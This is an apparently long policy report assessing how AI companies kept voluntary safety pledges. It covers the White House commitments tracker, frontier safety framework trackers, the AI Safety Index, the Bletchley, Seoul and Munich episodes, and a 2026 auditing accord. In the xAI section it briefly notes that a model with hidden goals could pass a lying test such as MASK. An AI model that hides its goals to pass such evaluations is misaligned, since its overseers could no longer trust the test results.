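The most detailed tracker is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored the 15 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The White House text sets out eight commitments in three pages and never specifies how much of anything is enough. The researchers took phrases from it and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. For example, companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. That commitment became three indicators:

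- Does the company store the weights in a suitably secure environment?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal them?
- Does it limit access to staff who need it for their jobs?

The eight commitments produced between two and seven indicators each, or 30 in all. With 16 companies, that made 480 scores.

Each indicator also needed a rule for awarding the point. For example, general cloud security did not count as protecting model weights. To get the point for external red-teaming, a company had to describe an organised exercise in which independent experts attacked its models to find weaknesses, and paying strangers to report bugs was not enough.

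### What counted as evidence

The researchers used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They first collected technical reports, usage policies and similar documents by hand. Then they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what each company had done on each indicator, and read the pages it linked to. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship at the cut-off date, such as OpenAI's o1.

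Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. They argue that excluding these sources is fairer, because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. But it also means that bad news reported by others, such as the internal emails The New York Times obtained about OpenAI's security, could not lower a company's score.

Companies scored zero where they disclosed nothing or their disclosure was inadequate. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The researchers acknowledge that a company could therefore keep the other seven and get no credit for doing so.

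In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review tried another method. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Asking can reveal facts that a search of public documents would miss, but a journalist has no more power than a researcher to check the answers.

### The results

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average for each commitment and how OpenAI earned its score.

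| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI's points |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% | 4 of 4 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 5 of 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 3 of 4 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 4 of 4 |
| Internal and external red-teaming | 35% | 3 of 3 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 2 of 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 2 of 2 |
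| Security of model weights | 23% | 2 of 3 |
| **Total** | **53%** | **25 of 30 (83%)** |

The average score for watermarking is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. None satisfied the graders on helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point because the fund's description covered the technology's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact.

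Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The scoring favoured members slightly, because belonging to the forum was enough to earn two of the four points for sharing information. Excluding those two points would shrink the gap only from 34 percentage points to about 30. Members may take their promises more seriously, or they may just have more staff to write reports.

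Companies scored better on public reporting than on protecting their model weights. This seems to fit the earlier prediction that companies more often keep promises that outsiders can check. It is weak evidence, though, because this method would produce the same pattern if every company kept every promise but said nothing about its security.

### Why the average has three values

Different versions of the paper give the average as 52%, 53% and 54%. An earlier set of scores adds up to 251 points out of 480, or 52%. The final set adds up to 256, or 53.3%. Three of the five extra points went to Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the other two to Salesforce and Scale AI. The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings gives 54% in the abstract but 53.3% in the main text. The 54% is probably an error, and 53.3% is the figure to cite.

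A change in Palantir's score also explains why the average for securing model weights is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The researchers first gave Palantir zero on this commitment, which left 11 companies at zero and an average of 17%. They later gave it all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. That left ten companies at zero, although the text still gives the number as 11. Palantir had disclosed nothing about protecting weights, so 17% is the better measure of what companies disclosed.

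This decision was debatable. Scale AI, whose flagship product was a planning tool for the military, received no such default, which would have raised the average to 29%. Scale AI also has a point in the final grid for sharing information with other companies, although according to the written explanation beside its scores, it did not earn one. Removing that point would lower the overall average only to 53.1%.

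### How much a company's score can move

OpenAI missed five indicators. It had disclosed no programme to detect insider threats and no trust and safety team with real authority. The graders found that it had not properly described its model's limitations or appropriate uses, and they did not count its education fund.

If silence counted as "unknown" unless the company had promised to publish, the insider-threat and trust-and-safety indicators would drop out, and OpenAI would score 25 out of 28, or 89%. Apple has 11 such gaps, so its score would rise from 4 out of 30 to 4 out of 19, or 21%. Leaving out points awarded by default would instead lower scores. Palantir received half of its 14 points for things it does not make, and without those indicators its score would fall from 47% to 30%.

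Weighting also affects the scores. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. The researchers also calculated scores that count each commitment equally, which lowers the overall average to 49%. The last column below is this report's own calculation from their data, using only the first four commitments, which cover testing, information sharing and security.

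| Company | All 30 indicators equal | All eight commitments equal | Only the 12 safety and security indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 92% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 67% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 50% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% | 8% |

When only safety and security count, OpenAI and Anthropic stay at the top and Apple stays at the bottom, but Google loses 19 points and falls behind Microsoft. The headline score is therefore unreliable for a reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risks.

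### Trackers for frontier safety frameworks

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps an index of the frontier safety frameworks companies have published. METR also compares the frameworks' contents, such as the risks they cover and the conditions for halting development, but does not grade them. Readers can use the index to check whether a company published a framework at all, which is the simplest question about the Seoul pledge.

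The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades each company's framework in its Seoul tracker. Unlike a list, a grade helps distinguish a serious framework from a thin one. But it combines whether a company kept its promise with how good the grader thinks the framework is. A company may have published everything it promised and still get a poor grade because the grader thinks its thresholds are too lax, so readers who want to know whether it kept its word need the two judged separately.

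Both projects judge documents. Neither can show whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, or what it did with the results.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies on expert opinion instead. Its researchers gather evidence, and an outside panel grades each company from A to F. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) converts these grades to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The institute publishes the index twice a year and hopes it will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute, 2026, two-page summary).

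Besides public documents, the panel for the December 2025 edition had survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented this as a gain for transparency. A survey can fill some of the gaps in what companies publish, but the companies write the answers themselves, and three of them didn't respond.

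For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under human control.

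The edition also found that companies had weakened their promises to pause. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, told Krishan that Anthropic's policy had once promised a unilateral pause if a model crossed certain thresholds. In the newest version, Anthropic would consider pausing only if its competitors did the same. OpenAI added similar conditions, and Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

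Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Krishan that the companies have "all broken promises now". Whether they have depends on what each company promised and to whom. A company that rewrites its own policy before reaching a threshold has weakened a promise, but may not have broken it. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky is harder to get around, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. Even so, outsiders would struggle to prove a breach.

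The index does not measure whether companies kept their pledges, so its grades can mislead people who read them that way. A company that never signed a pledge can still get an F. Anthropic came first in the same edition that criticised it for weakening its promise to pause.

### Disclosure is not conduct

A tracker based on disclosures can credit broken promises, and it can miss many kept ones. Suppose 70% of companies keep a promise, 40% of those publish proof, and the companies that break it publish none. Only 28% of companies would then receive credit. Of the 72% that received none, more than half (42 out of 72) would have kept the promise.

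A tracker's scoring method may reward a company that has done little. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Wang and colleagues had to choose their own threshold because the White House had asked companies only to commit "generally" to protecting children.

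Some low scores may also concern models that the promise never covered. The companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than any then on the market. Microsoft signed, but its flagship in the study was Phi-4, a small model probably well below that level. Its zero for external red-teaming therefore does not show that it broke its promise.

### Would another grader agree?

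Two researchers scored each of the 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people who each said yes to a random 53% of the items would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team then discussed the remaining 117 items. If it had settled all of them in the companies' favour, the average would have been 24 points higher than if it had settled all of them against the companies.

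Whether a company gets credit for a pledge can depend on the scoring rule. The paper's appendices contain two versions of Salesforce's scores. In one, Salesforce gets a point for internal red-teaming because it ran 19 exercises. In the other, which matches the final totals, it gets no point because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

The researchers published a reason for every score, so readers can see how these decisions were made. An expert panel can weigh evidence that doesn't fit a yes-or-no question, but another panel might well give different grades from the same evidence. Changes in rank between editions are also hard to interpret. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in summer 2026 while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies may have changed, but the list of companies being ranked had also changed.

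### Who runs the trackers

The Future of Life Institute wants binding rules, and Tegmark told Krishan that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough". The institute therefore has a reason to publicise broken pledges. Outside experts set the grades, which gives some protection against bias, but the institute gathers the evidence they see. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but this does not seem to have led to lenient grading of his company xAI, which has now failed the institute's index.

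METR helped develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks and needs companies' cooperation to test their models. It does not take payment from them for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. One of the researchers on the White House study helped draft the EU's code of practice for AI, and another later worked in government. None of these ties shows that a score is wrong, but a tracker should disclose them.

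### Keeping up with companies' edits

The White House study scored companies only once, so it cannot show whether a company later withdrew a safeguard that had earned it a point. When the study first appeared in August 2025, its evidence was already eight months old, and companies had since released new models and policies.

A list of links has a related weakness, because a company can replace the document behind a link. The Midas Project therefore keeps a separate log, called Watchtower, of changes that AI companies make to their policies. The AI Safety Index identified the weaker promises to pause by comparing old and new versions of policies in its summer 2026 edition. But its editions are six months apart, and a company can revise a policy and release a model under it in the same week.

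### Companies' objections

The researchers rejected several of the claims that companies made about their White House commitments. Meta said it had shared information on risks by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers replied that the commitment concerned information beyond what is already public. Meta has a reasonable case, since the text of the commitment never says that the information must be confidential. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for reporting flaws, but had not said whether the programme covered its AI systems. It could settle the dispute by clarifying this on its website.

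Companies can also argue that describing their security would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could be dangerous, but reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. Their argument is persuasive for basic facts, such as whether an insider-threat programme exists, but less so for evidence that the programme works, which an outsider would need to judge whether the company had kept its promise.

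Another objection is that companies never promised to prove anything in public. The researchers answer that the companies made these promises publicly and have said they support transparency. That justifies asking for evidence, but not treating silence as a breach. The researchers mostly avoid this mistake by defining a score of zero as a failure to find enough evidence, though a reader who sees only "13%" could easily miss the distinction.

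They also accept that some commitments made little sense for some signatories, and recommend that governments tailor future pledges to each company's role and require regular reports. Anthropic already has a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. This page is the company's own account, but it gives trackers specific claims to check.

### What a tracker needs to prove a breach

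Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every major model before release. The lack of a published test report would prove nothing. A statement from the only outside testers that they started work a week after the release would be strong evidence of a breach. To reach a finding like that, a tracker needs:

- **The exact promise:** a dated copy of the text, the name of the company that signed it, and the models it covers.
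- **A test fixed in advance:** a written rule for what would count as keeping the promise and what would count as breaking it.
- **Evidence of conduct:** test records, contracts, release dates, official findings or testimony from people who were there. Leaks and news reports should count if the tracker can verify them.
- **Three possible verdicts:** kept, broken and unknown, with silence counted as unknown unless the company promised to publish.
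- **A second grader:** someone who scores the evidence separately, with any disagreement published.
- **A right of reply:** time for the company to correct errors before publication, and space for its answer.
- **An archive:** a copy of every version of the promise, so that the tracker can judge conduct by the version in force at the time and report later edits separately.
- **Disclosure of interests:** the tracker's funders, its ties to the companies, and any position it takes on regulation.

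## What followed when AI companies fell short of their pledges?

Critics have accused AI companies of falling short of the pledges they made at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Munich. The companies could usually point to loose wording in the pledge, and no government is known to have penalised any of them. Several later did at least part of what their critics wanted, but it is hard to tell whether the criticism was the reason.

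### Bletchley Park: testing before release

On 2 November 2023, UK prime minister Rishi Sunak closed the Bletchley Park summit by announcing a "landmark agreement" with AI companies. He said governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

The published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was weaker. In it, the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and shared an "ambition" to put this into practice. No company promised to give a specific model to a specific body by a specific date. The text also gave each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the United States, not Britain.

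In April 2024 Politico reported that AI companies had not given most of the expected access to their models. According to the summary in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers had agreed to open their models to the UK's AI Safety Institute, but three had not yet done so before a release. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, named the three as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Politico's report, Meta's Nick Clegg objected to separate tests in every country, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said that testing before release was hard to put into practice.

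A committee of MPs said in May that it was "concerned", and asked the government which models the institute had tested before release and what it had found, Computer Weekly reported. Rowe adds in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about the problem, a spokesperson replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul, which were also voluntary, "speak for themselves".

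Access later improved. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). The criticism may have helped, but access might have improved anyway, because the institute was only months old when Politico's report came out and was still learning to run such tests.

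Outsiders still can't check whether companies are keeping to the understanding, because only the companies and the government know. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had shared their latest models before release. In an answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

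The three companies did not violate the published text in 2024, but if Sunak accurately described a private understanding, they probably broke that.

### Seoul: a framework by February 2025

The Seoul commitments were clearer because the 16 companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025, with the dates the companies published their frameworks.

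| What the company did | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one between signing and the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| Published a draft on time and a full version six months late | xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published none by late 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

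Four more companies had joined by early February 2025. Of these, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks by late 2025, and 01.AI and Minimax did not.

Nine of the original 16 therefore met the deadline, if any document labelled a framework counts. The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter test and announced, nine days after the deadline, that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil some part of the commitment. At least three of those ten, including Meta, must have published a framework that the graders found incomplete. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−.

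Most of the companies that published nothing seem to have offered no explanation. Mistral did defend its general approach when the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in 2026, telling Axios that customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need. That may be a reasonable way to run a business, but the Seoul text, which Mistral signed, has no exception for downloadable models.

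In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to make signatories keep their word. Clark (2025) replied for the government in *Artificial Intelligence* that it expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that its testing institute was discussing the frameworks with the major developers. Clark did not name any company that had missed the deadline or mention any penalty.

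The latest full review, from July 2026, found little change among the companies that had missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one, when both were already 17 months late.

Even the companies that published safety frameworks left a lot out. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. Many commitments were so vague that the researchers found it difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. A company could still meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework with commitments this vague.

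### xAI's missed date

xAI published an eight-page draft in time for the Paris summit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, describes it as largely placeholders. xAI said it would finish the document within three months, which set a second deadline of 10 May 2025. When that date passed, The Midas Project noticed, and technology news sites picked up the story (Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, was one of several writers to cover it).

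xAI does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. In July it released its most capable model, Grok 4, with no safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, recounted. The full framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and 191 days after the one set in Seoul.

In its new framework, xAI said it would not release a model that lied in half or more of its answers on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called this rule "very silly", because a model with hidden goals could behave well on such a test. The rule was still unusually easy to check, because anyone could compare a model's score with the limit.

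About a week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is, if anything, a bigger danger when the model can take actions on a computer. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

xAI has since rewritten the framework at least twice. The version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect, includes a statement that it complies with that law. The June 2026 version by xAI (2026) covers more risks and borrows its terms from the EU's code of practice. However, its rules for accepting risk no longer set a numerical limit on lying, and rely partly on "an overall judgment" of the evidence. The law seems to have produced a fuller document, but outsiders would find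 it harder to catch xAI breaking this one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

In Seoul, Google and the other signatories also promised to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate. They agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives no deadline for either promise.

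Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. Google called the March release a "preview" and said the detailed report would come with the final version. One governance expert called the first card "meager", according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

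On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, who called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK's testing institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had examined the model. They asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it
- publish safety reports on a fixed timetable
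- name the outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, that outside testers, including the UK institute, check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Time magazine reported that Google had not given the institute access before the release. Both statements can be true, because the institute may have tested the model afterwards.

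The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then, so the parliamentarians' complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. Google's conduct on outside testers was harder to defend, because it had promised to explain their role and for months would not confirm whether the institute had been involved at all. Google could still argue that a general description of its methods was enough.

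Other developers had similar disputes. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". This was a fairly good defence under the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, since OpenAI already sold stronger models.

Google faced no penalty, but its conduct may have improved. The parliamentary question of January 2026 was premised on Google having shared its next major model, Gemini 3, with the UK institute before release. But the improvement was uneven. Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the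 evaluations of the older model applied, and then that Google had done additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had already been running on that model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its own Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. It later joined the promise made in Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

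Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the commitment to pause. Anthropic announced the change itself and gave its reasons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

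Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gave another reason for it. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. Gallagher quotes him as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But if he is right that it existed, a strict promise can make the evidence needed to enforce it less reliable.

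Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added requirements to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to think it better for the company to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They still worried that Anthropic would be judging its own progress and that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

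### Did Anthropic break the Seoul text?

The argument that Anthropic fell short of its Seoul pledge is that the promise to stop makes no exception for competitors. Signatories must also set out processes for continuing "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy instead lets the company base a decision to continue partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what its rivals are already creating. Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report in such cases. The policy therefore contains a procedure for continuing when the Seoul text seems to require a company to stop.

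Anthropic has three possible defences. First, the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did, and the text expressly includes the paragraph on stopping among those approaches. Second, companies set their own thresholds and may take "other relevant risk factors" into account, which could include competitors' actions. Third, Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it had not released a model that the old policy would have held back.

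The first defence is weak because a promise to stop would bind nobody if a company could drop it just by explaining why. The third is stronger, because a company does not break a promise to stop until it fails to stop. On balance, Anthropic changed its own policy so that it no longer provides what the Seoul text asks of a framework, but there is no public evidence that it has broken the promise to hold back a dangerous model. It remains a Seoul signatory. If it released a model that it considered intolerably risky, because a rival had already done so, it could break its promise to governments while following its own policy.

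The problem also predates most of the criticism. Williams and Freund point out that the previous policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened it in the policy's second version, in October 2024. So by the Seoul deadline, Anthropic's framework already contained an exception that the Seoul text lacks, and The Midas Project still gave it the highest grade.

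No government seems to have objected to Anthropic's change. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked the company to reverse it. By then other leading developers had also weakened their promises to pause, which fits Williams and Freund's fear of imitation. However, OpenAI had added an exception for competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since endorsed the idea of a pause that all leading developers would join. The institute notes that none has offered to go first and that the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

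Anthropic also lost some trust because of the change. Williams and Freund report that many people had read the promise to pause as binding, despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of them complained that the company had made the promise look firmer than it was. Williams and Freund understand the scepticism but largely agree with Anthropic's reasons.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, three of them from April and May 2026. But in July the Future of Life Institute was still asking the company to restore its promise to pause.

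### Munich: deceptive AI in elections

In February 2024, a group of technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference. They agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*). The accord eventually had 27 signatories, and its eight commitments included detecting deceptive content, educating voters and being open with the public about their work.

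Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had seen too little concrete action. The fullest check came a year after the signing, in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, looked at three occasions on which signatories could report their progress:

- In May 2024 Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them. About 85% gave him some information.
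- The accord's own website published progress updates covering the period to September 2024. Fewer than half of the companies sent one.
- In December 2024 the Brennan Center itself wrote to all 27. Twelve answered.

Companies responded more to Warner than to the think tank, which suggests that they take a senator more seriously. But Warner also asked first, before the US election, and some companies may have felt they had nothing to add when the think tank asked.

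Even the figure of twelve overstates the response, because some replies contained very little. Google referred the Brennan Center to its existing update on the accord. In Amazon's reply, Schrantz (2025) described the company's work on security, testing and watermarks but did not mention elections.

The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them. Its *Appendix* (2025) explains that the Center gave the lowest rating both to companies that had not met a commitment and to those that had provided no information about it. Almost two-thirds of the lowest ratings went to companies that had sent no report. The assessment is therefore good evidence that many signatories broke their promise to be open with the public, but it does not reliably show whether they kept the other seven commitments.

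Companies that stayed silent faced no consequence beyond the Brennan Center's criticism. Nobody can say whether the accord protected any election. The center found no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024, but that might have been true without the accord too.

### Changed after pressure, or because of it?

| Episode | Levers | What changed afterwards | Evidence that the levers caused it |
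|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley testing | Press reports, a parliamentary committee | The UK institute got earlier access to some models | Weak, as the institute was also getting better at testing |
| Seoul frameworks | A public deadline, trackers | Six companies published by the deadline, but at least four did not | Fairly strong for the deadline, weak for the trackers |
| xAI's framework | A tracker, press reports, then state and EU law | xAI published late and later rewrote the document | Weak for the criticism, strong for the law |
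| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Press reports, a parliamentarians' letter | Google confirmed that the UK institute had tested the model, and shared Gemini 3 early | Fairly strong for the confirmation, weak for the early access |
| Anthropic's pause | A tracker, public criticism | Anthropic revised its policy again but had not restored its commitment by July 2026 | None |
| Munich accord | A senator's letter, a think tank's questions | Some companies described their work | Strong for the replies, none for conduct |

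In most of these cases a company changed its conduct after pressure, which is easy to establish from dates. Showing that the pressure caused the change would require evidence of what the company would have done without it.

Timing can provide some of that evidence if it is exact enough. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Five companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few days independently, so the deadline almost certainly affected when they published, though perhaps not whether they would have published eventually. Similarly, Google declined for months to confirm the UK institute's tests, then confirmed them on the day the letter came out.

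A company's own wording can also be evidence of why it acted. xAI cited California's law by section number in a document dated two days before the law took effect. By contrast, its August framework appeared three months after the criticism of its missed deadline, and nothing obvious connects the framework to that criticism.

In February 2025, the Midas Project criticised xAI and Mistral in the same press release. xAI published a full framework that August, but Mistral still had not done so by July 2026, which suggests that the criticism alone was not enough. xAI also attracted far more press coverage, so the comparison doesn't rule out that publicity helped.

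The best evidence that outside scrutiny affects companies would come from inside them, such as a draft that a manager had shelved until a journalist called, or minutes of a board discussing a tracker's grade. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in believing this, and the only evidence he offered was that more companies now answer the survey. Lawsuits may eventually produce firmer evidence, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal emails.

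## Can outside auditors make an AI pledge checkable?

An auditor working inside a company can read test records and internal messages without waiting for a leak or a court order. Outsiders could then learn whether the company had kept promises that trackers can only mark as "unknown." The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to hire such auditors, and in December they agreed on dates for hiring them. But the accord sets no minimum for the controls the auditors will check, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

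### Four layers of control

In the text that Webindia123 reproduced, each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
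- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design is familiar because large banks manage risk in much the same way. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps in some form.

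The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not this accord, and no developer from outside the United States signed it. A signatory that ignores all four layers faces no penalty.

### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed on with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The first two columns below follow the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and the third is this report's own assessment.

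| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell whether the company kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since a company could rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
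| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance | No, because a company can aim to hold a meeting and not hold one |

The dates are an improvement, because the September text gave none and several companies published their Seoul frameworks just before a deadline. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December 2026, receive its first report in 2028 and still have kept its pledge. When Stan's article appeared on 6 December, the first deadline was 25 days away, so no company had yet missed one.

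The deadlines are also in an odd order, since each company is due to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The board committee may then review compliance with standards only a few days old, probably without a report from the auditor. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would later have to judge its own advice.

### A standard to audit against

An audit compares what a company does with what it should do. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

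The accord's test is narrower. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose one developer designs a filter to block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and another designs one to block 60%. If both filters perform as designed, both developers pass. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness.

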